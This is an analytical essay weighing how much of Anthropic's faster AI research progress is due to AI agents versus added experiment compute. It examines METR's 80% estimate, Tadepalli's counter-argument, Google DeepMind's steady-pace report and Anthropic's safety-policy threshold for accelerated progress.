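In a post of 28 November, Tadepalli starts from METR's 80% and asks how much of it is due to compute. He points out that ruling out faster growth in *training* compute doesn't rule out faster growth in the compute that runs experiments. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, reports that by Tadepalli's count METR makes only one other statement about R&D compute, which is that it saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli's explanation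 is that Anthropic can add more.

His argument is about incentives. Agents let researchers try many more ideas. In interviews Barlark quotes, one researcher says people can "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones work, and another describes being short of ideas and compute but no longer of code. A sensible company would respond by buying chips or taking them from training and serving customers.

Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula and assumes that each extra unit of compute costs the same. Under those assumptions, a company whose researchers become K times as productive should also use K times as much R&D compute. Progress then rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K, with 55% of the increase due to AI and 45% due to compute. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to compute, and leaves 20% unexplained.

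The arithmetic is right, and the split doesn't depend on K. But the 36% is a prediction about what a company ought to do, and Tadepalli has no measurement showing that Anthropic did it. The prediction also varies considerably with the assumptions, as the table shows. Each row keeps the unexplained share at 20%.

| Assumption changed | AI's share | Extra R&D compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 36% |
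| Labour exponent of 0.3 | 24% | 56% |
| Labour exponent of 0.7 | 56% | 24% |
| Labour exponent of 0.9 | 72% | 8% |
| Each doubling of compute doubles the price of the next chip | 62% | 18% |
| Each doubling of compute raises that price 2.4-fold | 64% | 16% |
| Anthropic made only a third of the ideal increase (on a log scale) | 63% | 17% |
| Anthropic added no compute because of AI | 80% | 0% |

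Tadepalli's main result, that AI's share is below 50%, depends on the exponents, though he writes that it doesn't depend on the specific equation. AI's share passes 50% once the labour exponent exceeds 0.625, and Greenblatt considers 0.7 somewhat plausible. But Tadepalli points out that companies spend less on research staff than on R&D compute, which suggests a labour exponent below 0.55 and an even smaller share for AI. He considers the 90–10 split needed to support METR's figure implausible.

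The assumption about prices is weaker, and Barlark reports that Tadepalli concedes it is probably false. Anthropic paid significantly more than usual for the compute it rented at short notice in the third quarter of 2026. Other companies' demand probably explains some of the premium, but a company facing such prices would add fewer chips than Tadepalli's model predicts, and AI would deserve more of the credit.

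Barlark calculates that AI's share reaches 80% only if the price of additional compute rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. The formula gives 2.4, but the 80% is AI's share of the acceleration that AI and compute produced together. A fifth of the total acceleration is still unexplained, so AI's share of the whole is 64%. The same correction applies to his calculation that AI's share would be 80% if Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment. He doubts Anthropic was that slow, because he would be "shocked" if frontier labs did not obsess over compute allocation every month.

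These cut-offs reproduce METR's figure if METR's missing 20% is entirely the extra R&D compute. But then the starting split should be 55% for AI and 45% for compute, so AI's share is no longer below half. As Barlark presents them, the headline and the cut-offs rest on different assumptions about the 20%.

If compute and labour are poor substitutes, compute keeps more of the credit even when its price rises steeply. Barlark puts AI's share at under 75% when the price quadruples with each doubling. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and progress that doubles, AI's share is 66% if the analyst counts agents before the extra chips and 80% if the chips are counted first, an average of 73%. That average supports Barlark's claim, though again only as a share of the joint effect.

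Tadepalli also suggests a charitable reading in which the two sides barely disagree. METR may have credited AI with the effect of any compute that Anthropic added because of AI. The 80% would then be AI's total effect, and his 44% its direct effect. METR's public text doesn't settle this, and the evidence that might settle it is redacted.

He thinks the answer matters for policy, since a large role for compute strengthens the case for limiting R&D compute. I don't think the history settles the policy question. In Greenblatt's formula, halving experiment compute slows the search for better methods by 27% whether or not extra compute caused last year's acceleration. The effect of a limit depends on the formula's exponent and on how easily agents could make up for the missing experiments.

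### Google DeepMind's steady pace

Google DeepMind's October 2026 report suggests the opposite. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but the lab's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

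About 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. That figure counts an engineer who types one correction the same as one who rewrites half the change, so it doesn't show that the agents were of little help. At Anthropic, too, people still direct most of the work. The steady index is stronger evidence, though Google DeepMind's index and AECI may use different benchmarks.

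In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His statement and the October report's can both be true if the effect appeared only in the newest models, or if AI's help only offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. In the second case, the index would stay on its old trend even as AI did more of the work, and an analyst looking for acceleration would find none to attribute to AI. Kavukcuoglu gave no figure, so his remark is much weaker evidence than the October report.

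If the lab hadn't sped up by October, that could help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. It would also suggest that having AI write most of the code isn't enough to double the pace of progress.

### Anthropic's threshold

How much credit AI gets for faster progress matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold, "dramatically accelerated progress", at a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI. The threshold applies even if the company only expects the doubling.

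Anthropic's public statements have moved closer to that threshold. In the public version of its August risk report, it put the speed-up at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though an overall speed-up above 2 still seemed plausible to the company. In late September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. By early November, Cotra reports, it said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

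METR reviewed the August report alongside its main assessment. It calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had also accepted the February report's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate.

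The estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial. Nobody can measure the pace of progress precisely enough to say whether Anthropic was above or below 2 in July.

Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She also estimates how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. For overall progress to double while training compute grows at its old rate, the search for better methods must be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of 2 to 3. She gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so researchers must work 4 to 9 times as fast, the square of that range. Because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, she raises her estimate to about 10 times.

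She notes that this is close to the 12-fold gain that staff reported in informal polls. But METR gave those polls little weight, and the match holds only if Anthropic's experiment compute grew no faster than its old trend. If compute instead grew in step with researchers' productivity, as Tadepalli expects, a gain of only 2 to 3 times would be enough at the second step.

Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold also depends on how strictly one reads the condition about causes. If the overall pace of progress has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 80% of that on a log scale, AI alone made progress 1.74 times as fast. With Tadepalli's 44%, the figure is 1.36. Both are below 2, so Anthropic would not yet meet a condition that AI alone must double the pace. Cotra's reading requires only that the overall pace has doubled and that AI is plausibly the main cause. METR's estimate supports this,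 but Tadepalli's does not.

METR's baseline also differs from the policy's. METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic sustained a faster rate than METR's average before AI's contribution became significant, the multiple under the policy would be lower than METR's. If AI was already speeding up research by the summer of 2025, METR's baseline includes some of that speedup, and the multiple under the policy would be higher.

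### The figures that would decide

METR's guess and Tadepalli's argument yield predictions that Anthropic could check against its own records. If overall progress has doubled and AI, with any compute added because of it, explains 80% of this on a log scale, Greenblatt's exponents give the following figures. They ignore the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The lower end of each range assumes that all progress comes from better methods, and the upper end assumes that a third comes from larger training runs.

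| | Compute rose in step with AI's help | No extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| How many times as fast AI makes researchers | 1.7 to 2.1 | 2.7 to 3.8 |
| Experiment compute compared with its old trend | 1.7 to 2.1 times | No change |

The most useful single data series would be monthly experiment compute since early 2025, excluding final training runs and the inference that agents use. Experiment compute was already growing quickly before October 2025, and that growth helped produce the old rate of progress, so only growth above the old trend can explain an acceleration and support Tadepalli.

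Public spending data show little sign of such a break. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You finds that total compute spending has grown about fourfold a year from $433 million in 2023, and no faster than that in the year to the first half of 2026. Experiment compute could have reached twice its old trend only if its share of the total had roughly doubled. Anthropic could have done this by moving chips from training runs or serving customers, but that would be a big change, and someone at the company would know about it.

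Researchers' speed is harder to measure, but METR has begun to try. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

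That is the gain from one model to another, while the table compares working with AI to working without it, so the two aren't directly comparable. Speeding up a script is also an easily checked coding task, the kind agents do best. A company could run the same experiment on tasks from its own research, including some where the hard part is deciding what to test.

Monthly figures for staff agent use would help show whether agents could have caused the acceleration that began in October 2025. At OpenAI, the median researcher's spending on agents was still near zero in February 2026. If use at Anthropic followed the same path, agents can hardly explain the acceleration, and METR would seem right to suspect other causes in the first months. But Anthropic's staff already said in August 2025 that they used Claude in 59% of their work, so their use may have risen much earlier.

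Dean and Larsen propose logging which experiments agents launch. These logs would show whether heavier agent use led to more experiments or mostly to more code. Anthropic's compute contracts and internal allocation decisions would show whether it added chips because of its agents or had planned to add them anyway. Anthropic has published how it splits compute between safety and other research, but that split doesn't show either of these things.

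The same records from Google DeepMind would be at least as informative. If its researchers used about as many agent-hours each as Anthropic's, with models of similar quality, and its progress still stayed on trend, METR's 80% figure would be hard to defend. If they used far fewer, the two companies' reports would be easy to reconcile.
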